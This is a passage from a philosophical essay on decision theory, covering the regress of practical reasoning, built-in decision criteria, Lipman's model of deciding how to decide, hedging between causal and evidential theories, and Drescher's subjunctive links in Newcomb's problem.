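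Giving the Tortoise another desire doesn't help either. If it also wants to take the means to its ends, taking the umbrella will satisfy that desire too. But the new desire just gives the Tortoise another end with a known means, and it doesn't act on those.

Some philosophers use this result against the view, associated with David Hume, that all reasons for action come from desires. They argue that the rule about taking means can't get its authority from a desire, so Hume's followers rely on at least one principle that their theory doesn't explain. A follower of Hume can reply that an agent that is never moved to take any known means to an end doesn't really have that end, so the rule partly describes what wanting is and needs no separate authority. Most people who want to stop smoking but don't do what they know would help still try something at some point, so they aren't counterexamples.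 The Tortoise never tries anything, so it is unclear in what sense it wants to stay dry.

A designer can leave the question of authority open, because both sides accept that an agent needs beliefs, desires and a capacity to go from them to an action.

The agent also has to arrive at B, and it needs a criterion for that. Storing the criterion as a sentence, such as "an action is a means to whatever it makes more probable", won't help unless something in the agent uses that sentence.

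### Rules that operate without being believed

Yudkowsky's essay *Created Already in Motion* proposes that a mind needs "dynamics" as well as beliefs. Beliefs are data the mind stores, while a dynamic is something that happens in the mind as it runs, such as adding Y to its beliefs whenever they include both X and "if X then Y".

Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" to label actions that an agent should take. An agent may believe that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle, but it will still stand there unless it has a dynamic that turns actions with this label into movements. A rock has no such dynamic, and an argument cannot give it one.

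A reader called Ari objected that the Tortoise would ask for a second dynamic to run the first, then a third to run the second. Yudkowsky answered that dynamics do things rather than say them. This seems right, because the agent would need a second dynamic only if it had to read a description of the first and decide whether to follow it. A pocket calculator, for example, adds numbers without reading an instruction to follow its wiring.

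Ari also offered a more precise version of Yudkowsky's point. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Programming cannot give this ability to a machine that lacks it, because a machine that could simulate a universal one would already be universal.

Dynamics can be unreliable. Another reader of the essay said he had known that "aqua" means water without connecting it with "aqueduct". He suggested that people often miss such inferences because they never have the relevant facts in mind at the same time. An agent may similarly apply its criterion in some situations and fail to apply it in others.

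An agent also needs a dynamic to change its criterion. If it concludes that a different program would be better than its own, it will keep running the old one unless it can replace its program and is disposed to do so when it reaches that conclusion.

### Stopping at a belief or in a circle

A belief can't stop the regress by itself, because the agent also needs a dynamic that applies the belief. Some people would still prefer the agent to start from a belief that it accepts without proof, for example that an action is a means to whatever it makes more probable. The agent can state this belief, examine it and compare it with alternatives, which it can't do with a dynamic that it knows nothing about.

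The agent could instead justify its criterion in a circle, by using it to show that adopting it serves the agent's ends. This proves little on its own, because someone who makes decisions by horoscope can justify the practice the same way if the horoscope recommends reading horoscopes. Yudkowsky has defended a more careful version, in which a mind examines its rules using everything it knows, including the rules themselves, since it has nothing else to use. This may be a good way to check a criterion, but the agent can't get its first criterion this way.

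*A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) describes a parallel regress for agents that repair their own failures. Such an agent has to assess its performance, but the assessment may also fail, so the agent has to assess that too. The paper considers four ways to stop:

- base the assessment on feedback from the environment
- rely on primitive capacities
- tolerate imperfect repair
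- revise the concept of self-repair so that the regress doesn't arise

It argues that each has a drawback. One difficulty with feedback is that the agent has to interpret it. The person with headaches in Dawid's example had plenty of feedback about aspirin and could still have misread it.

### Could the built-in criterion be wrong?

Another reader of *Created Already in Motion* objected that an agent that has to start somewhere may still start in the wrong place. Suppose a designer builds an agent that treats an action as a means to whatever good thing last followed it. This agent avoids the regress, but if it once won at cards while wearing a hat, it will put on that hat whenever it wants to win.

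One reply is that an agent can start badly and improve. If the agent with the hat also keeps records and compares them, it will notice that it loses just as often with the hat on. But an agent corrects itself by its own standards, which may themselves be faulty. For example, keeping better records couldn't correct the reward learner's habit of comparing single choices in Newcomb's problem.

Another reply is that a criterion can be good even if the agent can't show that it is. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion about people who are unsure which norms to follow. They argue that at least one norm must apply to everyone, whatever people believe about norms. On this view, a built-in criterion is less worrying if something other than luck explains why it works. Natural selection would explain this, since it removes agents whose criteria serve them badly. But it only tests criteria in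 the conditions past generations lived in, and an agent may face new conditions.

If a person designed the agent, that person had to choose its criterion. *The AI-design regress* (Robinson, 2025) argues that designers of AI systems face a regress similar to the one for people who are uncertain about norms. It argues that the existing strategies for that problem either stop at too arbitrary a point or are too difficult to implement, and it proposes a different strategy for designers. Still, a designer is in a much better position than the Tortoise, because she already has a working criterion. She can choose one for the agent, though she can't be sure it is the right one.

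### Deciding how to decide

Economists encountered a similar regress when they tried to model people for whom thinking takes effort. Such a person might choose the best procedure for deciding by weighing the effort of further thought against the benefit of a better choice. But finding the best procedure also takes effort, and so does finding the best way to look for it. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that a model can include all these levels.

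His example is a choice between a guaranteed $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows these terms but not whether the number is prime. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, so that both options have an expected value of $100. If it knew the answer, it would take $200 half the time and $100 otherwise, for an average of $150.

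The agent could try a calculator. Suppose this takes $20 worth of time and there is a 60% chance that the calculator can handle the number. Trying it is worth 0.6 × $150 + 0.4 × $100 − $20 = $110, so it beats choosing at once. The agent could also check the manual first and use the calculator only if it is powerful enough. That is worth 0.6 × ($150 − $20) + 0.4 × $100 = $118 before subtracting the cost of checking, so the agent should check first if checking costs less than $8. The agent may not know how long checking will take, but it may have ways to find that out too.

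Lipman starts with the agent's actions and its uncertainty about them. He adds every procedure that could reduce this uncertainty, then the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, then the procedures for reducing that, and so on. He wants a set of options to which this process adds nothing new.

In general, adding all the finite levels isn't enough. A procedure could begin with a calculation about the first level, continue with one about the second, and keep going up. It belongs to no finite level, so it becomes a new option once all of them are in place. Lipman therefore continues the series into the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the finite numbers, and proves that it eventually stops growing. The finite levels are enough if three conditions hold together:

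- Each calculation has only finitely many possible results.
- There is a finite limit on the number of steps in a procedure.
- There is a finite limit on how many levels of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on.

The general result requires much less. Adding new options must not change how good the existing ones seem to the agent, and there must be some limit, which can be infinite, on how many levels a single calculation draws on. If the agent could perform every conceivable calculation, the series would never stop, because there would be at least as many calculations as subsets of the possible states, and a set always has more subsets than members.

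The economist, not the agent, works through this series in order to describe all the agent's options and how they look to the agent. The agent takes whichever option seems best, which may be to act immediately or to think more. The proof doesn't show how to construct the set of options for a real person, and it takes the agent's impressions as given. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

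In Lipman's model, the agent has a built-in criterion. Every option seems good or bad to it to some degree before it does any calculating, and it takes the one that seems best. Lipman defends this by asking what else could explain the behaviour of someone who thinks one option is best and takes another. He shows that an agent with such a criterion can be uncertain about how to think, at every level, and still have a definite choice. His result doesn't supply a criterion to an agent without one.

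### Doubting the criterion itself

An agent may also be unsure which criterion is right. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better by $979,000 under the evidential criterion, while taking both is better by $1,000 under the causal criterion. If the agent weights these differences by its confidence in each criterion, it should take one box unless its confidence in the evidential criterion is below about 0.1%. But the agent could also doubt this weighting, since it is another rule for choosing.

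Under some conditions, a series of such doubts still leads to a definite answer. Suppose an action yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. One theory assigns the action its average result, 0.5. A more cautious theory assigns it the midpoint between the average result and the worst one, 0.25. The agent gives each theory a probability of 0.5. It then applies the same two theories to its uncertainty about which value is right, and repeats this at each further level.

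| Level | Averaging theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3281 |

At level 2, for example, the average of 0.5 and 0.25 is 0.375, and the midpoint between 0.375 and the lower value, 0.25, is 0.3125. The gap between the theories shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach one third.

For any finite set of actions, the series converges to a single value for each action if the following conditions hold:

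- The agent considers finitely many theories, and each gives a value for every action in every case.
- Small changes in the values that a theory starts from make only small changes in its results.
- The agent gives the same theories the same probabilities at every level.
- When the possible values of an action differ, its correct value lies strictly between the highest and the lowest.

If the series continues into the transfinite, it converges without the second and third conditions.

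The last condition excludes a theory that values each action by its worst possible result. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of yielding 1 and otherwise yields 0. The agent is 99% confident in the averaging theory and 1% confident in the worst-case theory. The averaging theory values the action at 0.99 at the first level and 0.9801 at the second, and the value shrinks by another 1% at each further level, approaching zero. The agent would eventually prefer a guaranteed 0.0001 to this action. If it also had a little confidence in a theory that values actions by their best possible result, the range of values would never shrink and the series would give no answer.

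An agent can therefore doubt every particular theory and still know what to do, as long as it doesn't doubt the conditions. Accepting them largely takes the place of a built-in criterion. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the possible states don't depend on what the agent does. This excludes the version of Newcomb's problem in which the choice is evidence about the box, so an agent can't use the proof to decide how to divide its confidence between the evidential and causal criteria.

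### Does the built-in criterion have to be causal?

The four steps of the regress don't mention causes. A dynamic can stop the regress by taking the action with the highest evidential expected utility, by performing surgery on a causal graph, or by following subjunctive links. The argument shows that some criterion must be built in, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

An agent's dynamics are causal processes, but that doesn't give the agent causal knowledge. Someone might object that causation is still built in, because when an agent labels an action and then performs it, the label causes the movement. The same is true of any physical agent, including a thermostat. A calculator can't work without electric currents, but it doesn't need to represent anything about electricity to add two numbers.

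People who take one box in Newcomb's problem can accept Dreier's rule, as can those who take both. The rule might also seem to favour the causal criterion, because it concerns things *by* which an agent will get what it wants, and "by" suggests causing. But one-boxers believe that by taking one box they will get the million, while two-boxers deny that taking one would get them anything extra. The two sides disagree about what a means is, and the rule covers only what an agent should do once it has found one.

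An agent also doesn't have to keep the criterion it starts with. It can't learn its first criterion from results, because it would need some way to decide which results count in favour of an action. Even Drescher's schema mechanism started with a criterion. But an agent that starts with an evidential criterion and can revise it might find evidence that a causal one would serve it better. It could then adopt a causal criterion that nobody had built in.

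## Can a criterion be chosen by applying it to itself?

An agent that can replace its criterion must at first use that same criterion to judge which replacement would be better. In a 2009 comment on Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Drescher suggested building a decision theory on this procedure. He called the theory Metacircular Decision Theory.

What follows from an action depends on which facts the agent leaves out when it supposes that it takes the action. Drescher's idea was that the agent should choose those facts itself, much as it chooses its actions:

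1. It lists the sets of facts it could leave out.
2. For each set, it works out which action it would take if it reasoned that way, and how good the outcome would be.
3. It adopts the set that leads to the best outcome.
4. It repeats the evaluation, now reasoning in the way it has just adopted, until its choice stops changing.

When the choice stops changing, the agent has reached a fixed point, meaning that if it uses the criterion to choose among criteria, it picks the same one again. Drescher expected this to take only a few rounds, and he allowed the agent to approximate if the full calculation was too hard. He proposed this kind of consistency as the theory itself, rather than only as a test for a theory already worked out.

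The procedure handles the example of actions A6 and A7 well. The agent reaches the better outcome when it leaves out the fact that it maximises value, so it adopts that way of reasoning without a designer having to specify it.

### Reconsidering at 7 a.m.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs a criterion to carry out step 2. To work out how good the outcome would be if it reasoned differently, the agent must imagine adopting a different program and calculate the benefits, and its current theory determines what counts as a benefit of adopting that program. Agents that start with different theories might therefore reach different fixed points, or cycle.

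His example is a causal agent that reconsiders its criterion at 7 a.m. To put numbers on it, suppose the agent will face two Newcomb problems at noon, each with the same payoffs and predictor accuracy as before. One predictor examined the agent's program at 6 a.m. and has already filled her box or left it empty. The other will examine the program at 8 a.m. The agent compares three rules:

- The causal rule takes both boxes in both problems.
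- The one-box rule takes one box in both problems.
- The mixed rule takes one box if the prediction comes after 7 a.m. and both boxes if it came before.

Rewriting its program at 7 can affect what the predictor finds at 8 but not what is already in the other box. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the 6 a.m. predictor filled her box. By the causal calculation, the rules have these values:

| Rule adopted at 7 a.m. | Prediction at 6 a.m. | Prediction at 8 a.m. |
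|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box rule | *p* × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Mixed rule | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The agent adopts the mixed rule, which is at least as good as the others in both columns. Suppose it reconsiders at 9 a.m., now using the mixed rule. It treats the 8 a.m. prediction as varying with its program, so switching to two boxes there would cost it $979,000. It treats the 6 a.m. prediction as settled, so switching to one box there would cost it $1,000. The agent therefore chooses the mixed rule again, which means it has reached a fixed point.

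At noon the agent still takes both boxes in the earlier problem. The 6 a.m. predictor will usually have foreseen this, so such agents average $11,000 from her, while agents that were always going to take one box average $990,000. The agent can know these figures and still keep its rule, because nothing it does after 7 a.m. can change what she did at 6 a.m.

The cut-off also depends on when the agent happened to reflect. If it had first reflected at 9 a.m., both predictions would already have been made, and it would have taken both boxes in both problems.

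An evidential agent that reconsiders at 7 a.m. instead treats its adoption of a rule as evidence about both predictions, so the one-box rule is worth $990,000 in each column. It adopts that rule and has no reason to abandon it. Two agents with the same information and desire for money can therefore both follow Drescher's procedure correctly and still disagree about the 6 a.m. box.

An agent that uses the evidential criterion to choose a criterion won't always choose the evidential one either. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) discusses a "transparent" Newcomb problem, where the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about the contents. The predictor expects this and usually leaves the million out. If the agent could choose a rule before looking, it would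 choose to take one box whatever it sees, because it would expect $990,000 from that rule and only $11,000 from a rule of taking both.

Yudkowsky suggested that timeless decision theory, or the related updateless theory, might be the fixed point for someone who starts from human common sense. He added that this couldn't strictly be true yet, because both theories still had open problems, such as how to respond to another agent's conditional strategy.

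### Choosing a rule and choosing an act

A causal theorist can accept everything that happens at 7 a.m. and still deny that it counts against the causal theory. A commenter on *Can you control the past* imagines two people, Alice and Bob, with "unshakable faith" in that theory. They agree that they would take both boxes if they faced the problem unexpectedly, but they commit now to taking one box in future, and extend the commitment to all similar problems. They end up with a strategy much like Yudkowsky's without doubting the causal theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (LessWrong is the online forum where Drescher and Yudkowsky had their exchange) similarly proposes to explain such strategies as cooperation with one's past self.

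The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is uncontroversial that people who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. But he says this turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. If so, the value of committing at 7 doesn't show that taking one box at noon is a good decision.

This is a better description of a person who has tied her own hands than of Yudkowsky's agent. An agent with the mixed rule is still a choice machine at noon, so it still makes a decision. It differs from its earlier self only in which facts it leaves out when comparing its actions.

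Drescher replied to Yudkowsky that his proposal had been "hastily specified" and was too simple-minded to be correct, but he still wanted something to do its job. He pointed out that each decision theory can be described as using its own kind of "if". Causal decision theory is about what would be true "if-causally" the agent acted, and timeless decision theory is about what would be true "if-timelessly" it did. Once the theories are described this way, we can look for a higher standard that determines which kind of "if" is right for choosing, and why.

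He also thought that people need such a standard. They probably aren't hardwired to follow timeless decision theory, so they would have to be persuaded that following it, or building machines that follow it, is for the best. He wanted this to hold even if a predictor had examined them before they were persuaded. This assumes that people's decision-making is flexible enough to change which "if" it uses. If it isn't, he said, they might not be able to adopt the theory.

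The agent in the 7 a.m. example can rewrite its own program, but no argument based on causal benefits can persuade it about the 6 a.m. prediction. A standard that could persuade it would have to be based on something else.

### Success as a standard

The obvious criterion is success. One-boxers usually end up far richer than two-boxers, so they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the assumption behind this question, which is that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

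Greene defends a version of this view he calls "success-first". False beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can all keep an agent from its goals, and he finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who tests whether a drug works and only later explains why.

One of his models is the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives neither a reason to prefer heads, so they would choose at random and match half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say heads, so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is a rational rule, regardless of how people explain it.

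Greene doesn't think that one-boxers' wealth vindicates the evidential theory, because evidential agents end up poor in the transparent problem. He also rejects the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, because she rewards agents for a predicted choice, whatever theory leads them to it. He thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up poorer here.

A success test needs some limit on which problems count. In an exchange in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one side imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. The other side replies that someone could invent a world like this for any theory, and that only fair problems count. Greene similarly excludes problems where the rewards depend on which theory an agent uses, but keeps problems where the rewards depend on what the agent does or what someone predicts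 it will do.

### What the test holds fixed

To say that a criterion succeeds is to say that having it leads to good outcomes, and the theories disagree about what "leads to" means. Greene's own description of the experiments makes this clear. An experimenter has to decide what to vary and what to hold fixed, and her decision determines who wins:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Winner, boxes closed | Winner, contents shown |
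|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't causally affect | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act | Everything the act gives no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| The agent's theory | Everything the theory doesn't causally affect | One box | One box |

Greene argues for varying the theory. Doing so also gives the intuitive answer in the smoking lesion problem, because neither the choice to smoke nor the theory behind it affects who has the lesion.

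A case from Ahmed supports his approach. Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting for him in the predicted city. The man can pay $1 to let an unpredictable coin decide. About half of those who pay survive, while nearly everyone else dies, so a successful theory would recommend paying. It is less clear that paying is the best act, because going to Damascus after a toss seems to have the same effects as going without one, except that it costs $1 more.

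But a committed causal theorist can refuse to vary the theory. She can say that she was asked what to do at noon, and that by noon her theory has already had whatever effect it will have on the predictor. Greene can tell her that people with her theory do worse, but she already accepts that. He would have to convince her that the effects of having a theory bear on which act is rational, and the experiment can't establish that.

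Greene's test also has a cut-off. He says the experiment starts when the agent can adopt a theory, and measures only the effects from then on. If a predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the experiment measures the success of whatever produced the agent, and Greene doesn't count it as a test of the agent's rationality. The mixed rule has the same kind of cut-off at 7 a.m. If the agent could first have adopted a theory at 7, Greene's test would also treat the 6 a.m. prediction as settled.

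Greene finds related trouble in earlier theories of this type:

- David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. He left that time open, and in Newcomb's problem the answer depends on whether it falls before or after the prediction.
- Edward McClennen tied the time to an actual resolution. An agent that learns of the prediction only when it reaches the boxes has made no resolution, so it takes both.
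- Christopher Meacham dropped the need for an actual resolution. His agent follows the strategy it would have chosen with its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence.

On a causal reading, Meacham's agent must estimate, without any evidence, the probability *r* that the prediction is still to come. With an almost perfect predictor, a one-box strategy gains about $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't. The agent should choose that strategy if *r* × $999,000 is more than (1 − *r*) × $1,000, that is, if *r* is above 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence could have a definite value for *r*. He thinks functional decision theory might avoid the problem, because it relies on the output of the agent's decision function instead of on causes and times.

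An agent might try to avoid these choices by keeping a record of what has worked. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that an agent that learns this way ends up following the evidential theory, like the reward learner in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist could reasonably object that such a record favours the evidential theory from the start.

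### Hedging between theories

An agent that isn't certain which theory is right doesn't have to pick one. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, William MacAskill (2016) proposes that it should take this uncertainty into account, as it would any other. In the simplest version, the agent weights the value each theory gives an action by its confidence in that theory, as in the earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem. It can compare these values because the two theories agree about ordinary choices, where nothing correlates with the action except its effects.

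MacAskill argues that hedging explains why people side with the causal theory in the smoking lesion and with the evidential theory when Paul considers pressing the button that kills all psychopaths. The figures used earlier for these cases illustrate this for an agent who is 15% confident in the evidential theory and 85% confident in the causal one.

| Option | Evidential value | Causal value | Hedged value |
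|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −23.8 | −9 | −11.2 |
| Abstain | −6.4 | −14 | −12.9 |
| Press the button | −89 | 8.9 | −5.8 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent smokes and does not press the button, as most people think it should. It would do the same with any confidence in the evidential theory between about 9% and 22%. It would also take one box in the standard Newcomb problem, where far more is at stake according to the evidential theory.

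MacAskill thinks this weakens the intuitive case for the evidential theory, since people who take one box might have only a little confidence in it. A fairer comparison would make the stakes equal for both theories. Suppose the opaque box holds $20 or nothing, the transparent box holds $10, and the predictor is almost perfect. The evidential theory favours one box by $10, and the causal theory favours two by $10. Someone who wants to take one box for a million dollars but not for $20 may be hedging between the theories.

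Hedging also affects the agent at 7 a.m. The stakes for the 6 a.m. prediction are the same as in the earlier calculation, so hedging favors the one-box rule unless the agent's confidence in the evidential theory is below about 0.1%. The agent's fixed point therefore lasts only while it has almost no doubt about the causal theory. This is one way an agent could be open to persuasion in the sense Drescher wanted.

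However, there is more than one way to hedge. A causal hedger weights the theories by its present confidence in them, while an evidential hedger uses the confidence it would have given that it acts in a certain way. These can differ if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about which theory is right. In the $20 problem, suppose it is almost certain beforehand that the opaque box is full, and is 51% confident in the evidential theory. If it took both boxes, it would become only 40% confident in it. One box is worth $20 under either theory, and the hedged values of taking both are:

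- Causal hedger: 0.51 × $10 + 0.49 × $30 = $19.80
- Evidential hedger: 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $30 = $22

The causal hedger takes one box and usually gets $20, while the evidential hedger takes both and usually gets $10. Causal theorists can therefore ask the evidential hedger why it isn't rich. The example is contrived, since few people would revise their decision theory because of what they had just done. But it shows that one-boxers can't rely on that question at every level.

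An agent that has to choose between ways of hedging seems to face the regress again. One answer is that it can stop when every method it takes seriously recommends the same action, and causal and evidential hedgers nearly always agree. Another is that any theory of choice under uncertainty has to stop somewhere. A theory that ignored uncertainty would avoid an arbitrary stopping point, but it would be useless to an agent that doesn't know everything.

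Neither answer guarantees a result. Suppose an agent doubts, at every level, whether to average values in the normal way or to use a cautious rule, which averages the square roots of each option's advantage over the worst one. It gives the normal rule a probability of 18/23 and the cautious rule 5/23. At the first level, the normal rule puts option A ahead by 1 and the cautious rule puts option B ahead by 4. At the next level, the agent applies both rules to this disagreement:

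- Normal rule: A gets 18/23 × 1 = 18/23 and B gets 5/23 × 4 = 20/23, so B is ahead by 2/23.
- Cautious rule: A gets 18/23 × √1 = 18/23 and B gets 5/23 × √4 = 10/23, so A is ahead by 8/23.

The rules have swapped sides, and the cautious rule's lead is still four times as large as the other rule's. If the agent treats only the ratio between the leads as meaningful, and rescales them to 1 and 4 before moving up each level, the rules swap at every level forever. Without the rescaling, the swapping would soon stop. Unlike the series of doubts that converged on one third, the rescaled series never settles, so it gives no answer.

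An agent programmed to hedge once and then act doesn't have this problem, because it never asks whether hedging is right. But its choices still depend on its initial confidence in each theory. If it started with no confidence in the evidential theory, hedging would leave it with the mixed rule, and it would still take both boxes from the 6 a.m. predictor.

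## What is Drescher's subjunctive link, and is it distinct from the other two?

Drescher thinks an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something it can neither change nor cause, as long as that thing would be the case if it acted. Clark reports that *Good and Real* calls this a "subjunctive means-end relation". The causal agent that reconsiders at 7 a.m. ignores the 6 a.m. prediction because nothing it does can change that prediction now, which Drescher thinks is a bad reason. The *Transcript* of Drescher's 2009 talk sets out the cases meant to make the relation believable.

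### A choice about the distant past

Suppose the universe is deterministic, so only one future can follow from its complete state at any moment. Drescher defines a property P that a state has if and only if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being up a billion years later.

Now suppose that, on a whim, Drescher wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago. He only has to raise his hand. If he does, the earlier state was one that leads to a raised hand, so it had P. Otherwise, it lacked P.

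Drescher doesn't change the past by raising his hand, since the earlier state either had P all along or never did. Raising his hand doesn't cause the past either, because causes normally come before their effects, and Drescher takes causal relations to describe how the universe computes later states from earlier ones. He still claims to have exactly as much choice about P as about whether to raise his hand. Someone who wanted the past to have P, but left his hand down because the past can't change, would make the fatalist's mistake and miss an easy chance to get what he wanted.

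Drescher's book also has a more ordinary case, in which he defends taking one box by comparing it to crossing a street, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's paradox*. A rational agent in a deterministic universe is deciding whether to cross a street that may be busy. Whether she will get across safely is already settled, but she should still wait for a truck to pass, because it would hit her if she stepped out. This seems unsurprising, since stepping out would also cause the accident. The raised hand is a harder case because the action doesn't cause the outcome.

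A sceptic could accept the raised-hand case but think it shows very little. Saying that the ancient universe had P may just be a roundabout way of saying that Drescher's hand is up now. Similarly, a runner who wins a race today makes it true that yesterday was the day before her victory, but she hasn't affected yesterday. Money in a box seems different, because it is there or not whatever anyone does later.

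### From the raised hand to the million

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem connects the two. His predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent's surroundings a few minutes before the choice and simulates what will happen, faster than it really happens. She puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. If I take only the opaque box, the state of the universe at the time of the snapshot was one that leads to my taking only that box.
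2. If the state was like that, the simulation showed me taking only that box.
3. If the simulation showed this, the predictor put the million in.
4. So if I take only the opaque box, it contains a million dollars.

By the same reasoning, if the agent takes both boxes, the opaque one is empty. Step 1 is the raised-hand case on a scale of minutes, and steps 2 and 3 are ordinary cause and effect. This answers the sceptic, because properties like P may seem trivial by themselves, but they matter if someone can detect them and act on them. For example, the fact that yesterday was the day before the runner's victory would have mattered a great deal to anyone who knew it yesterday and placed a bet.

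A two-boxer can still object to step 1. She can agree that taking one box would show what the earlier state was, but deny that the earlier state would have been different if she had chosen differently. When she supposes that she takes the other option, she holds the past fixed and gives up something else, such as the laws of nature. She would say the same about the raised hand. If Drescher in fact keeps his hand down, the laws lead from the ancient state to a lowered hand, so on her view that state would still have lacked P even if he had raised it. Drescher keeps the laws and lets the past vary. His example illustrates this approach but doesn't give the two-boxer a reason to adopt it.

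Drescher admits that such a predictor is physically implausible and requires more than determinism. He thinks she is at least logically possible, as long as her simulation doesn't have to include its own result. This is one reason the box is opaque. If the agent could see inside, the simulation would have to show the box's contents, which depend on the simulation's result.

Drescher also discusses the complaint that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. He replies that the agent, unlike the unlucky student, knows about the rigging and can allow for it. This reply is weaker than it looks. A student who knew about the marking scheme could get full marks by writing wrong answers, and a causal theorist would advise her to, because her answers cause her marks. But the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses after the predictor has filled the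 box or left it empty, so it can allow for the rigging only if Drescher is already right that it has a choice about the contents.

### When the agent can see the million

Drescher makes his most surprising claim about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor always shows the simulated agent a million dollars in the large box, so that the simulation doesn't have to include its own result. She then puts a million in the real large box if the simulated agent takes only the large box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both.

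Drescher later stressed that this predictor finds out what the agent would do on seeing the million, or what its program returns when given that input, which isn't necessarily what the agent will really do. The difference matters for contrary agents, which take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. A predictor who had to forecast such an agent's actual choice would fail whether she filled the large box or left it empty. Drescher's predictor leaves it empty, because the contrary agent would take both boxes on seeing the million.

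Suppose an agent looks into the large box and sees the million. It can take that box for $1,000,000 or both for $1,001,000. Drescher says it should still take only the large box. He agrees that the money is there and won't vanish. But he claims that if the agent were to take both boxes, the large box would be empty, contrary to what the agent sees.

The subjunctive and evidential links lead to different choices here, because an evidential agent that can see the million takes both boxes. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which many of the students who took one box came to agree that their reasoning also applied when the boxes were transparent. He concluded that few of them were evidential theorists. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely the predictor will put in the million. Drescher's claim is stronger,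 because he recommends one box even to someone who has made no commitment and is already looking at the money.

The obvious objection is that a million dollars in plain view can't depend on what the agent does next. Drescher replies that people who accept his reasoning do better, because people who would take both boxes never see the million. He concedes that his advice is too counterintuitive to defend decisively in a short talk.

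He could also point out that an agent supposes something contrary to fact whenever it considers an option it will reject. The agent near the cliff never goes that way, but it correctly thinks that it would fall if it did. But this agent only has to imagine a different future, while the agent with the transparent boxes has to imagine that something it can see isn't there. Our everyday practice of thinking about what we might do therefore gives Drescher's advice little support in the case of the boxes.

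An agent can also have a causal reason to take one box. The agent that sees the million might be the simulated one, in which case its choice causes the real box to be full or empty. If it gives this a probability of just 1% and cares about what the real agent receives, taking both boxes loses an expected 0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990 and gains an expected 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. But an agent that takes one box for this reason relies on a causal link and doesn't need a subjunctive one. The argument fails if the predictor works out the agent's choice by analysing its program, without running a copy that could wonder whether it is real.

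The objection is harder to answer in a later variant, where the large box contains the million if exactly one of two computations, D and E, comes out true. D predicts whether the agent takes one box, and E has nothing to do with the agent. Two-boxers for whom E is true therefore get the million. A commenter asked why an agent that already sees the money shouldn't choose to be one of them by taking both boxes. Drescher replied that the agent can't choose this if a consequence of taking both boxes is that the large one would probably be empty.

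An agent that sees the million knows that either D is true and E is false, or the other way round. If it supposes that it takes both boxes and keeps the visible million fixed, it has to conclude that E is true, and it expects $1,001,000. If it keeps E fixed instead, and E is probably false, it has to conclude that the box would probably be empty. Drescher's reply assumes the second way of reasoning without showing it is right. In the same discussion, he said he knew of no convincing, worked-out theory of this kind of reasoning.

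*Good and Real* goes further with a version involving two simulations and a random event. The agent sees that the large box is empty and can work out how the random event turned out. Drescher argues that it should leave the $1,000 anyway, because an agent that does so would have received the million if the event had gone the other way. If both results were equally likely beforehand, this policy was worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. He recommends using these original odds even though the agent now knows the result. He thinks this is easier to accept if the event was quantum and every possible result really happens, as the many-worlds interpretation holds.

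This case stretches the idea of a subjunctive link. In the raised-hand case, the desired fact is true if the agent acts. Here, the box is still empty even if the agent leaves the $1,000. The million would have been there only if the random event had gone differently, so the agent gives up money for an outcome it knows it won't get. Someone could accept everything Drescher says about settled facts and still deny that the link extends to this case.

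### Two players with the same problem

Drescher's next case, the prisoner's dilemma, has no predictor. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating. Each cares only about her own winnings in this single round, which are as follows.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $99 | $0 |
| You defect | $100 | $1 |

Let *c* be the probability that the other player cooperates. If your choice doesn't affect *c*, cooperating is worth $99*c* and defecting is worth $100*c* + $1 × (1 − *c*) = $99*c* + $1. Defecting is therefore always worth $1 more, which is the standard game-theoretic argument for defecting. If both players reason this way, each gets $1 instead of the $99 each would get if both cooperated.

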